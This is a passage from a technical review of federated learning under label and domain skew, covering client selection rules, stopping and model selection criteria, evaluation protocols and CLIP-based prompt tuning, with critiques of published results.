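Wu and colleagues, who use entropy to give more weight to clients with varied labels, also propose selecting clients that differ from the rest. They argue that some clients in a federation are redundant because other clients' data can stand in for theirs, and that the server can leave these clients out.

Suppose that the server trains on S of the M participating clients and weights them equally. Theorem 2 concerns the gap between R_joint, their error measure over all participants, and the self-information weighted risk on the chosen clients. The gap is at most

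b (3 − 2S/M − 1/S) H(Z_1, …, Z_M) + (b/S) I,

where b is again the largest possible loss and I is the mutual information between the data of all participants and the data of the clients left out. In plain terms, leaving out a client costs little if its data carry little information.

Theorem 3 replaces I with a sum of cross-entropies, one for each client left out, and adds terms for the limited number of training examples. The cross-entropy between clients i and j is the average of ln(1/P_j(z)) over client i's data. It is low when i's data is likely under P_j, so the bound is tighter if every client left out resembles another participant.

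Neither theorem gives the argument much support. The mutual information between a whole and one of its parts is the entropy of the part, so Theorem 2 favours leaving out clients with low entropy and does not measure redundancy. The bound is also too loose to be useful. Both risks lie between zero and b H(Z_1, …, Z_M), so the gap can't exceed that value, but the bound's first term alone exceeds it when the server leaves out even one of three or more clients. In Theorem 3, the cross-entropy is infinite if the client left out has a label that the other client lacks, which is true of every pair among hospitals A, B and C.

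Both selection rules are better seen as heuristics. They use gradients as a stand-in for data, because clients with similar data tend to have similar gradients. Every client sends a gradient before the first round, and the server stores the latest one from each.

The minimax rule looks for clients without a close peer.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every two gradients in the table. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
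2. For each client, find its highest similarity to any other client.
3. Select the clients for which this value is lowest.

The convex hull rule treats each client's gradient as a point, finds the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and selects the clients at its corners. An absent client's gradient should fall inside or near this shape, so a weighted average of the corner gradients should match or approximate it. Under label shift and with a single local step, this is the same geometry that FedPALS uses for label mixes.

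In the model with only three biases, the first updates of A and B have a cosine similarity of −0.97, those of A and C −0.75, and those of B and C 0.56. The minimax rule therefore selects A first, and B and C tie because each is most similar to the other. The rule scores clients one at a time, regardless of whether the chosen set covers all the labels. If only two hospitals see a rare disease and their patients are alike, their updates will be similar, so both rank last and the server may leave out the disease.

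The hull rule has a different problem because it can select every client. It selects all three hospitals because three points that are not on a line always form a triangle. Likewise, 40 gradients from a network with thousands of parameters will almost always all be corners of their hull. The rule can exclude clients only after the server reduces the gradients to a few dimensions, and the selection then depends on the reduction method.

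Wu and colleagues tested the rules with the set-up they used for their entropy weights, in which 40 of 100 clients train and the test data have the mix of all 100. They used α = 0.5 on EMNIST-10 and α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and added Shakespeare's text, treating each speaking role as a client.

| Selection | EMNIST-10 | CIFAR-10 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax rule | 82.3 ± 4.7% | 42.0 ± 1.0% | 43.5 ± 0.8% |
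| Convex hull rule | 82.1 ± 4.6% | 42.9 ± 1.1% | 43.6 ± 1.0% |
| Random | 69.4 ± 5.4% | 38.9 ± 1.0% | 37.3 ± 1.1% |
| Power-of-choice (highest loss) | 76.3 ± 4.5% | 39.2 ± 1.3% | 42.6 ± 1.7% |
| Most similar gradients | 59.8 ± 6.3% | 32.2 ± 3.1% | 22.2 ± 1.4% |
| All 40 participants | 80.1 ± 5.5% | 41.6 ± 1.2% | 43.2 ± 1.8% |

Both rules beat random selection by 3 to 13 points. Their lead over training on all 40 participants is within the spread between runs, so the safest conclusion is that a well-chosen subset does no worse than the full set. Choosing the clients with the most similar gradients does much worse than random selection, which supports the claim that redundancy within a round is harmful.

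However, the EMNIST-10 figures are hard to explain. Training on all 40 participants gave 98.7% accuracy on their own test data and 80.1% on the mix of all 100 clients. If α = 0.5 applied to each label separately, the 40 clients would hold about 40% of every label, give or take 7 points. Such a small difference in label mix could not lower accuracy by 19 points. The real skew may have been stronger, or the two test sets may differ in some other way.

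With a larger network (ResNet-18), the minimax rule still beat the active selection baseline on CIFAR-100 and NICO. The hull rule fell behind active selection late in training on CIFAR-100 and did no better on NICO, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of building hulls for complex models.

The gradient table also takes a lot of server memory. A gradient for ResNet-18 takes about 45 megabytes, so a table for 40 clients needs almost two gigabytes, and one for a million phones is infeasible. Entries for clients that have not trained lately are out of date, because they were computed on an older global model. The server must also have access to each client's gradient, which encrypted sums are meant to prevent.

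Mislabelled data can make a client's gradient look unusual, so both rules may favour faulty clients. Wu and colleagues combined the rules with the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Late in training, their accuracy came close to that reached without label noise. The combination is awkward because the server seeks out unusual clients and then discards their most unusual values.

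### Choosing clients with high loss

*Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Cho, Wang and Joshi, 2020) introduced power-of-choice, the strongest partial-selection baseline in that comparison. The server samples d candidate clients, with probability proportional to how much data they hold, and sends them the global model. Each candidate reports its loss, and the server trains on those with the highest losses. If d equals the number of clients trained per round, the selection is random, and a larger d favours high-loss clients more strongly.

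This speeds up training but can change where the model ends up. In the earlier example with one parameter, client 1's loss is lowest at 0, client 2's is lowest at 1, and the pooled optimum is 0.75. Suppose only the client with the higher loss trains in each round, for one local step. Starting from θ = 0, the model passes 0.63 in three rounds, whereas averaging both clients takes nine. With this selection rule, the model then hovers around 0.63, where the two losses are equal, rather than settling at 0.75. The point of equal loss is also the solution to the agnostic federated learning objective, so a strong preference for high losses amounts to optimising for the worst client.

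Cho and colleagues prove a bound with the same trade-off for smooth, strongly convex losses. They define the selection skew r as the average excess loss of the chosen clients divided by that of the whole federation, where excess loss is measured from each client's own best value. Random selection has r = 1. One part of the bound shrinks with training, and faster if r is large. The other part does not shrink and is proportional to

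Γ (r_opt / r_min − 1),

where Γ measures how much the clients disagree at the pooled optimum, r_opt is the largest skew there, and r_min is the smallest skew anywhere. Taken literally, r_min is zero in the example above, because the chosen client has no excess loss at its own optimum, and the bound is then infinite. The argument makes more sense if r is measured along the path that training actually takes.

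On Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, α = 0.3 and three clients per round, random selection reached 64.9% accuracy and power-of-choice with d = 6 reached 76.5%. Random selection with ten clients per round reached 71.2%. A variant of power-of-choice in which the server reuses the loss each client reported when it last trained did just as well and needs no extra communication. At α = 2, increasing d improved accuracy until the gains levelled off. At α = 0.3, d = 6 did better than larger values, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the bias. These accuracies were measured on pooled test sets, so they are clearer evidence of faster training than of better generalisation.

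### Labels that come with a background

A balanced set of labels can still mislead the model if each label comes with its own background. *Diversity-Driven Learning* (Németh, Fanì and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FedDiverse. Each client sends the server three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how unevenly its labels are spread, how unevenly its backgrounds are spread, and how well one predicts the other.

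Clients don't usually record backgrounds, so they have to estimate them. After one or more rounds of ordinary training, each client trains a model with a loss that encourages it to learn easy patterns. The images this model gets right probably have the label's usual background, and the ones it gets wrong probably don't. The client trains a background classifier on the label whose two groups are closest in size, then applies it to all its images. The method assumes there are only two backgrounds.

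The server selects clients for each round in groups of three. It draws the first with probability proportional to how strongly the client's labels and backgrounds are linked. It then picks the client whose three numbers, after rescaling, have the smallest dot product with the first client's. Finally, it computes the cross product of the two clients' numbers, a vector at right angles to both, and picks the client whose numbers align best with it.

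This last step does not always work as published. If the first client has only a label–background link and the second has only uneven labels, the cross product points towards uneven backgrounds, as intended. If the second client instead has only uneven backgrounds, the cross product points away from uneven labels, so the server picks the client with the most even labels. Ignoring the sign would fix this.

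Németh and colleagues tested FedDiverse on seven datasets, including photos of water and land birds in front of water or land. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of label and background in a balanced test set. The test set has a new mix of these combinations, but both backgrounds occur in training, so no domain is held out. FedDiverse beat random selection by 1.4 to 4.3 points on six datasets and by 11.7 points on the bird photos, where it reached 54.1%. With true background counts instead of estimates, it would have reached 58.9%.

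Power-of-choice did better than FedDiverse on two datasets, the bird photos (56.8%) and a set of dog pictures with a strong link between breed and background. A client whose images break the usual link probably has a high loss, so choosing clients by loss may find it without estimating the backgrounds.

### Faulty clients and a target unlike the federation

Some servers exclude clients whose data looks poor. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, tested when this helps, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and ten per round. In one experiment, 90 clients had evenly distributed labels and ten held only two, four or seven labels. Excluding those ten lowered accuracy on the pooled test set, although training converged in fewer rounds. It also removed a tenth of the training images, which may explain much of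 the drop in accuracy, since the other 90 clients already covered every label.

In another experiment, 80% of the clients had wrong labels that followed a fixed pattern, such as every 1 labelled as a 2 and every 2 as a 3. Excluding the faulty clients was better, even though this left only a fifth of the federation.

It is hard to tell clients with mislabelled data from clients with skewed labels. Tsai and colleagues score each client by testing its model on data that the server holds. The score falls as mislabelling increases, but it is also low for clients with few labels, whose models can't recognise the other labels. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't separate the two causes. A server that filters on it would therefore drop some of the skewed clients that their own experiment showed to be useful.

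In *Beyond Non-IID*, Xie, Su and Mi (2026) consider training a model for one target when the server has a few labelled examples from it. All available clients train, and the server averages their models. It then leaves out one client at a time and measures how much the loss on those examples rises. Clients whose removal raises the loss most get the most weight, and the server keeps only the top few. The method saves no computation, because clients train before the server selects among them.

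The similarity rule picks clients whose label mix is close to the target's. The test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of which were kept in each round. The target's label mix was drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with the same α as the clients' mixes.

| Selection | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.3% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| Power-of-choice | 52.0% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Similar label mix | 80.6% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
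| Leave-one-out | 92.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |

The choice of clients matters a great deal under strong skew and hardly at all at α = 2. Elsewhere in the same paper, random selection scores 56.5% at α = 0.1 in what seems to be the same setting, so ten-point differences at that α may be noise. Power-of-choice scores below random selection in all three columns. But in a separate test where only four of the 20 clients shared the target's labels, it scored 62.8% with four clients per round, while random selection scored 14.8%. A client's high loss on its own data is a poor predictor of whether training on that client will help on another data source.

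The leave-one-out scores became unreliable with only ten labelled examples from the target, but 50 examples worked nearly as well as 2,000. The method from Xie and colleagues therefore needs more information about the target than FedPALS, which uses only the target's label mix, but it can also detect when a client's images are unhelpful for reasons other than its labels.

### Unusual clients or a representative set

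The two approaches often select similar clients. When each client holds two labels, clients with dissimilar gradients usually hold different labels, so selecting them also gives a fairly balanced round. The selections differ when some labels are rare in the whole federation.

Suppose that five of 100 equally large clients have cases of a rare disease and the server picks ten clients per round. If it picks at random, about 58% of rounds include none of the five. Always including exactly one of them avoids this and raises their share of the training from 5% to 10%, which is a small distortion. A server that picks the clients with the highest loss might include all five for a while, which is half the round. As the model learns the disease, their losses fall and the server picks other clients. But if their data is mislabelled, their losses may stay high, and they could take up half of every round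 until training ends.

A representative set of clients should therefore work better when the target resembles the pooled data, and when the server can't check its clients' labels. Its advantage should be largest when rounds are small and local training is long, because a missing label does the most harm then. Favouring unusual or high-loss clients makes more sense if the labels are reliable and the target may have many cases that are rare in the federation. If the server knows the target, choosing clients to match it is better than either approach.

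*FedLECC* (2026) groups clients with similar label mixes, then favours the groups and clients with high losses. This seems a sensible compromise because the groups limit how many near-identical clients can enter a round, but the server would still favour a group of mislabelled clients.

There is little direct evidence. Lutz and colleagues did not compare FedEntOpt with any rule that favours unusual or high-loss clients, and Wu and colleagues did not include a rule that balances labels. Neither group tested on a held-out domain. In that setting, client selection could at most change how often the model trains on each known style.

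## Which round's model and which settings to keep

Every round produces a new global model, and the federation must choose one. A later model can be better on the pooled data but worse at a new hospital, and a change in the label mix alone can cause this. Suppose the three hospitals' model has these accuracies after 40 and 80 rounds.

| | Round 40 | Round 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 92% | 86% |
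| Label 2 | 60% | 80% |
| Label 3 | 86% | 80% |
| Pooled mix (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| New hospital's mix (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 82.0% | 81.2% |

In the extra 40 rounds, the model learns to recognise label 2 but becomes somewhat worse at recognising the other two labels. Overall, this improves performance on the pooled data but slightly worsens it on the new hospital's data.

A real target can lose more accuracy. In Listo Zec and colleagues' PACS experiment, FedAvg's accuracy on the target fell as training went on, which they attribute to its aggregation weights.

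### What each stopping rule needs

| Rule | What the federation needs | What it shares beyond model updates |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | A number of rounds fixed in advance | Nothing |
| Model stops moving | A threshold for the change per round | Nothing |
| Best pooled validation | Some data set aside at every client | Each client's number of correct answers |
| Best held-out domain | A source in another style that does not train | That source's score |
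| Best on target-like data | The target's label mix, or labelled examples from it | Correct answers per label, and the target's mix |

With pooled validation, clients should report their number of correct answers rather than vote for a round. In the example, hospitals A and C would vote for round 40, since A scores 85.6% at round 40 and 84.8% at round 80, and C scores 87.2% and 81.2%. Only B, with 73.0% and 80.0%, would vote for round 80, which has the better pooled accuracy. Adding up correct answers gives the right choice, provided each hospital sets aside the same fraction of its data. The server needs only the totals, so an encrypted sum can hide each hospital's figures.

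Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, ran into this problem when choosing between two versions of a jointly trained classifier, one identical for every client and one adapted to each. A vote based on clients' own held-out data picked the adapted version in every test, including those where the shared version was better. Their replacement estimates accuracy on the whole federation as

E = Σ_c p_c a_c,

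where p_c is label c's share of all the clients' examples and a_c is the accuracy on that label. For the shared version, a_c combines the evidence of every client that holds the label. Each client also sets aside at least one example of every label it has, because a random sample would almost never include a label with one or two examples. The estimator was not right every time, but no simpler rule was as consistent. Kanpak and colleagues compared two versions of a model and not many rounds, but the estimator should carry over, since the global model of any given round is also a single model that all clients can test.

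If the server replaces p_c with the target's label shares, the same formula selects a model suited to the target's label mix. In the example, it would keep round 40 for the new hospital. The formula needs no images from the target, but it assumes that only the label shares differ (label shift), so it cannot detect errors caused by a new scanner.

### Choosing on a held-out domain

Bai and colleagues hold out one domain of each dataset for validation and another for testing, and split the remaining domains into training, validation and test data. On PACS, they use art paintings as the validation domain and photos as the test domain. They train for a fixed number of rounds, between 10 and 80 depending on the dataset, and keep the model that scored highest on the validation domain. They also use that domain to choose each method's settings, in a search of eight runs.

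An earlier version of the benchmark, with five datasets, gives scores for choosing on the held-out domain and for choosing on the training domains. The two rules gave the same score in 140 of 160 federated results. In the other 20, choosing on the held-out domain gave the better model 17 times. Most of the differences were on PACS, and they were largest when each client held a single domain.

| Method (PACS, λ = 0) | Chosen on held-out domain | Chosen on training domains |
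|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93.8% | 89.6% |
| FedProx | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| SCAFFOLD | 92.4% | 87.9% |
| FedDG | 95.2% | 89.5% |
| FedGMA | 84.5% | 81.8% |

The choice of rule changes results by 3 to 6 points here, which is more than the reported gain of many methods. It also affects the ranking, because FedDG leads FedAvg by 1.4 points under one rule and ties with it under the other.

Bai and colleagues recommend validating on a held-out domain when a federation has several training domains, and on the training domains when it has only two or three. Their comparison leaves out the main drawback of the held-out rule, because it excluded the art paintings from training under both rules. A real federation with three domains would have to give up a third of its styles to validate on one of them. The validation domain must also resemble the eventual target in relevant ways. Art paintings are probably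 a better guide to performance on photos than sketches would be.

### Stopping without validation data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Rounds*, propose a rule that uses only the global model's parameters. Let δ_r be the distance between the model after round r and the starting model. The server computes the growth rate

g_r = |δ_r − δ_{r−1}| / δ_{r−1}

and stops once g_r has stayed below a threshold, 0.01 in the main experiments, for ten rounds in a row.

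The test of the new stopping rule used medical images and 100 clients, with ten clients per round and a maximum of 500 rounds. For FedAvg on skin lesions at α = 0.1, two rules based on validation loss and accuracy stopped at rounds 29 and 39, with test accuracies of 44.9% and 47.2%. The new rule stopped at round 79, with a test accuracy of 58.3%. Averaged over ten training methods, its advantage on this task was about 16 points at α = 0.01 and 3 points at α = 1.

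The most likely reason for the gain is that the rule trains for longer. FedAvg reaches 66.1% in the same setting in the paper's comparison of methods, which apparently uses all 500 rounds, so all three rules stopped too soon. When ten skewed clients train per round, accuracy can fluctuate from one round to the next, so ten rounds without improvement are weak evidence that training has finished. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by running every round and choosing a model afterwards, although this saves no computation.

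The growth rate also falls for a reason unrelated to learning. If every round moved the model the same distance in the same direction, g_r would be 1/(r − 1). It would drop below 0.01 at round 102, and the rule would stop training at round 111, however much the model still had to learn. The rule also uses no data, so it can't detect when accuracy on a new source begins to fall. It seems most useful for stopping runs with poor settings early, a use that Lee and colleagues also test.

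### Choosing on data that resemble the target

For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and PACS, Listo Zec and colleagues chose the stopping round, the training settings and FedPALS's penalty strength μ on validation data that reflect the target. On PACS, where the target lacks one label, they removed that label from validation images of the training domains, so the validation set has the target's labels but not its style. They argue that the server knows the target's label mix anyway, which is fair for FedPALS. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, however, the validation set provides more information than the label mix alone. The target and clients draw their images from the same dataset, so a validation set with the target's mix is as good as labelled data from the target.

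Choosing the round by its score on the unseen hospital overstates how well a method would do on unknown targets, because a federation that knew nothing about that hospital could not have known which round to keep. Applying the same rule to every method makes the comparison fairer, but all the scores are still higher than such a federation should expect.

It also favours methods with more settings to try. For FedPALS on PACS, Listo Zec and colleagues tried four values of μ. If four settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would on average beat the typical one by about one standard deviation, which is roughly three points here. FedPALS leads FedAvg by about four times that, so chance can't explain most of its lead.

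The iWildCam result is more fragile. Listo Zec and colleagues reused the training settings that Bai and colleagues had published for FedAvg and chose μ on the benchmark's validation set. The largest μ did best, but it beat FedAvg by only 0.01. Since FedPALS approaches FedAvg as μ grows, a wide enough search on target-like data is unlikely to make it do worse than FedAvg.

The scores given here come from their appendix and are for PACS and iWildCam models chosen on validation data. The main text describes this as source validation data and the appendix as held-out data. Either way, the PACS lead remains when the selection images come from the training domains, provided they have the target's label mix. Neither table includes results for models selected on data with the pooled label mix, which is all that a server without information about the target would have.

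Selection can also happen on the test set. Lee and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy over three values of its method-specific setting, but FedAvg and SCAFFOLD have no such setting, so each has only one result. On skin lesions at α = 0.1, the leading method beats FedAvg by 3.5 points, and part of that gap may come from taking the best of three results.

### Rounds, local epochs and learning rate

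A setting such as the learning rate can matter more than the choice of method. On the same skin-lesion task, Lee and colleagues found that ten methods averaged 15.2% accuracy at a local learning rate of 0.1, 25.0% at 0.01 and 68.1% at 0.001. At 0.001, the ten methods were all within 3.5 points of each other. That was the smallest rate they tried, so a smaller one might do better. Researchers who tune their own method carefully but run FedAvg at a default rate could easily report a large gain that has nothing to do with label skew.

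The number of local epochs is harder to compare across papers because experiments that vary it hold different things fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of rounds fixed when they tested FedLC, so more epochs meant more computation. Listo Zec and colleagues kept total computation fixed, with 150 rounds at one epoch and only about four at 40 epochs. In that test, FedAvg beat both FedProx and SCAFFOLD at 40 epochs, even though those two methods were designed to make long local training safer.

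In one study that tuned the number of local epochs, one epoch worked best on every task. In the benchmark by Bai and colleagues, few rounds with long local training worked best on PACS. These results are compatible because the tests differ in the number of clients, the skew and the kind of target. They mean that a number of epochs chosen for one α or one kind of test may be poor for another, and that a paper should report epochs, rounds and total computation together.

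### Differences between random seeds

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In some studies, including the CIFAR-10 experiments by Listo Zec and colleagues, it also fixes the split and the target. Those experiments used eight seeds per method, and FedPALS led FedRS by 5.5 points at α = 0.1. If the published spreads are the true ones and the runs are independent, detecting a real gap of that size with 80% probability at the usual 5% threshold would take about 116 seeds per method.

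Comparing methods on the same split and target for each seed, then averaging the differences in their scores, would need far fewer runs. A target that is hard for every method would lower all the scores, so its effect on the differences would largely cancel out. Readers can't make this comparison afterwards from standard deviations published separately for each method.

In the benchmark by Bai and colleagues, the better methods mostly have standard deviations of about two points on PACS. With that much variation, detecting a true gain of one point takes about 63 independent runs per method, and detecting a gain of two points takes 16, but Bai and colleagues report three. Their appendix also mentions reporting the best of four runs, without explaining how this fits with the averages in the tables.

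An average can hide failures. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, averaged 0.29 ± 0.50 over three scores on CelebA with all the data in one place. Those figures are possible only if two scores were about zero and the third was about 0.86.

A small spread across seeds can also mislead. On iWildCam at λ = 0.1, SCAFFOLD's small lead over FedAvg is more than twice either method's standard deviation, so it probably isn't due to the choice of seed. But every run used the same 48 test cameras, so the spread doesn't show whether SCAFFOLD would also lead on another 48.

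### A protocol for a fair test

1. **Splits.** Publish the label counts that each client received, along with α and its convention. Test at least one strong and one mild skew, with 50 to 100 clients, as Bai and colleagues advise. Keep the pooled test set, new label mixes, non-participating clients and held-out domains as separate tests.
2. **Selection rule.** Choose it before looking at any test score, and allow it only the information that the real federation would have. Apply it to every method, and report the last round's score next to the selected one.
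3. **Baselines.** Always include FedAvg, and add equal weights if the new method changes the weights. Give each baseline as many tuning runs as the new method, covering learning rate and local epochs, and extend the search if the best value lies at its edge.
4. **Seeds.** Let each seed draw a new split and new starting weights, and give all methods the same draws. Report the average difference between methods and its standard error. Run a few seeds first to see how many the claimed gain requires.
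5. **Targets.** Use several label mixes, including some that no weighting of the clients can match. For domains, let each one serve in turn as the test and, in separate runs, each of the others as validation. With PACS this gives 12 combinations, each with two domains left for training. Report the worst target as well as the average.

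## Starting from a pretrained model

Hospitals in a federation rarely have to start from random weights, because they can download a model trained on millions of public images and adapt it together. *Where to Begin?* (2022), a Meta AI study of four standard benchmarks, found that starting from pretrained weights raised accuracy by up to 40% and reduced the harm from differences between clients. It recommended testing new methods from both random and pretrained weights.

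Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. Clients then train only a small part of it.

### Why label skew may do less harm

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers f(x), and the other does the same for a phrase. Pretraining makes the two lists point in similar directions when the phrase describes the image. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog":

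p_c = exp(cos(f(x), t_c)/κ) / Σ_j exp(cos(f(x), t_j)/κ),

where t_c is the text encoder's output for label c and κ is a constant. This works without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors and freezes both encoders. In the federated version, PromptFL, clients train these vectors and the server averages them. If all labels share a prompt of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each, each client trains 8,192 numbers, compared with about 150 million in the whole model.

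CLIP computes the vector t_c from the label's name and uses it in place of that label's weights in an ordinary network's last layer. A label that is missing from a client's data therefore still starts with a sensible score. Sharing one prompt across labels also makes it harder for training to lower one label's score without changing the others.

Good features also shrink the updates, because a local step changes a label's bias in proportion to the gap between the label's share at the client and the model's average probability for it. If the model classifies every scan correctly with certainty, this gap is zero at every hospital, however skewed the labels. If it instead gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05, one step at hospital A with η = 1 changes the biases by (+0.07, −0.02, −0.05). For the earlier model, which ignored the scan and predicted the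 pooled label mix, the changes were about four times as large, at (+0.30, −0.07, −0.23). Client drift should also be smaller, because the clients' optima are closer together.

### Prompt tuning on skewed labels

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Prior-Guided Federated Prompt Calibration*, averaged prompts with FedAvg over ten clients for ten rounds. The table gives the global model's accuracy on single-domain datasets, so it does not measure generalisation to unseen domains. The last column adds their method, GGTPC.

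| Dataset | CLIP without training | α = 0.5 | α = 0.09 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.01 with GGTPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | | | 93.3% | 92.2% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.9% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 78.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.7% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by only 2.4 points when α drops from 0.09 to 0.01. If α applies to each label separately, the average client's effective number of labels falls from 2.2 to 1.1. By comparison, accuracy in the FedAvg runs of Liao and colleagues, which also had ten clients, fell by 18.5 points when α dropped from 5 to 0.1.

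Part of this stability comes from the high starting point. On CIFAR-100, federated training adds 14.4 points to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy at α = 0.5 but only 4.8 at α = 0.01. The heavier skew therefore removes two thirds of the gain from training, although final accuracy falls by less than ten points.

GGTPC recovers most of that loss. For each label, clients send the server their number of examples, average feature vector and covariance matrix. The server combines these into one covariance matrix per label for the whole federation, which describes how the features of images with that label vary. Clients then add random noise shaped by this matrix to their own image features, and sample their rare labels more often. GGTPC requires clients to share even more information about their labels than FedPALS does.

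Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Luo and colleagues' PromptFL baseline scores 2 to 4 points below their own FedAvg with prompts on CIFAR-100, although the two methods are nearly the same.

### Few parameters can still drift

*Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (Ma, Cheng and Xu, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that training only a small part of the model is safe. Five clients trained for 20 rounds on half of the labels of each of nine datasets. The table gives average accuracy on test images with those labels, using either 16 training images per label at each client or all the data. In the last row, no two clients share a label.

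| Split | CLIP without training | PromptFL, 16 images per label | PromptFL, all data | FedDTL, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even labels | 79.8% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 94.1% |
| α = 0.5 | 79.8% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| α = 0.3 | 79.8% | 83.4% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| α = 0.1 | 79.8% | 80.4% | 75.8% | 92.4% |
| Separate labels | 79.6% | 82.2% | 63.0% | 91.6% |

When trained on all the data under strong skew, PromptFL performs worse than the model it started from. More data makes it worse, probably because clients take more local steps per round and drift further. Luo and colleagues may have avoided this by training for only ten rounds, but the optimisers and datasets also differ between the studies.

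Another baseline used LoRA, which trains small matrices added inside the encoders. On seven of the datasets, its score fell from 91.8% with even labels to 58.1% with separate labels. Limiting the number of trainable parameters is therefore not enough to prevent drift.

FedDTL, the proposed method, moves part of the training to the server.

1. Each client trains LoRA matrices in its image encoder, using the server's current text features for all labels.
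2. It sends back the matrices and a feature list for each of its images.
3. The server averages the matrices and trains the text encoder on the feature lists from all clients.
4. Once training accuracy levels off, clients switch to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions on slightly noisy features.

Step 3 matters most for skewed labels because it trains the text side of the classifier on pooled features that cover every client's labels. Adding it to the LoRA baseline raised accuracy from 58.1% to 86.7% when clients had separate labels. However, the server sees a feature list for every image. Sending only 16 lists per label reduces this exposure and lowered accuracy by about one point.

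No client trained on the other half of each dataset's labels. CLIP can still classify images with those labels because it needs only the labels' names, and it scored 82.1% on them without further training. At α = 0.1 with all the data, PromptFL scored 58.0% and FedDTL 76.6%, so federated training made the model worse at diagnoses that no client had seen.

### Adding domain skew

*FedDEAP* (Zheng, Ju et al., 2025) combined label skew with domain skew by splitting each domain of PACS and DomainNet among three clients. The method gives each client two prompts. The server averages one, which should capture what the labels mean, while the other stays at the client and captures that client's style.

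A small network also maps image features towards fixed target directions, one per label, with equal angles between every pair. Since these directions never change, a client that has no examples of a label can't move that label's target.

FedDEAP beat its four baselines at every α tested, with the largest lead at α = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Zheng and colleagues show these results only in a plot, so exactly how much skew reduced performance is unclear. Every test domain was seen in training, because they split each domain's images 80:20 into training and test sets. A new hospital would also lack the private prompt that FedDEAP trains at each client.

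Their main experiment compares random and pretrained weights, with one client per domain and no added label skew. The retinal images come from a diabetes dataset that Zheng and colleagues divided into four domains by resolution and brightness.

| Model | PACS | DomainNet | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 24.2% | 33.8% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 70.9% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
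| CLIP without training | 93.2% | 80.7% | |
| PromptFL | 96.9% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| FedDEAP | 99.1% | 86.3% | 75.5% |

The random start is a weak baseline on PACS, as guessing among seven labels would score about 14%. PromptFL beats the pretrained ResNet by 26 points on PACS but by only 3 on the retinal images. The benefit of CLIP seems to depend heavily on how closely the task's images resemble pictures on the web.

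Ma, Cheng and Xu tested FedDTL on ten labels of DomainNet, with each of the six domains divided among three clients. Training used all six domains, so this test also has no unseen domain. These are average accuracies with all the data. FedMaPLe trains prompts for both encoders, and pFedMMA shares only part of what each client trains.

| Method | Even labels | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
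| CLIP without training | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| PromptFL | 89.0% | 88.7% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| pFedMMA | 87.3% | 83.1% | 77.1% | 67.2% |
| FedMaPLe | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| FedDTL | 93.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.5% |

Label skew has little effect on FedDTL and FedMaPLe. But CLIP already scores above 96% on four of the six domains without further training, so skew can do little damage there. Nearly all of FedDTL's gain at α = 0.1 comes from the other two, where it raises accuracy from 62.9% to 87.6% on quick doodles and from 75.3% to 84.1% on infographics. With only ten easy labels, this is a lenient test of robustness, though pFedMMA still loses 20 points on it.

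In *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* (2026), clients have no labels and use CLIP to guess them. The experiments again split each domain of DomainNet and OfficeHome among three clients, at α = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The proposed method, FedUR, had the highest average accuracy on both datasets.

### Whether an unseen domain is really unseen

Some federated prompt-tuning papers hold out a domain. *Federated Domain Generalization with Domain-specific Soft Prompts Generation* (2025) leaves out each domain of PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet in turn and keeps the remaining domains on separate clients. *FedMVP* (2025) tests separately on unseen domains, labels and datasets. In both cases the clients never train on the test domain, but CLIP's pretraining data may have included images from it.

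Yu, Zhang and colleagues raised this objection in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) for models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They used centralised data and, for each held-out domain, compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

| Held-out data | Last layer only | Whole network |
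|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| TerraInc, average | 37.6% | 48.1% |

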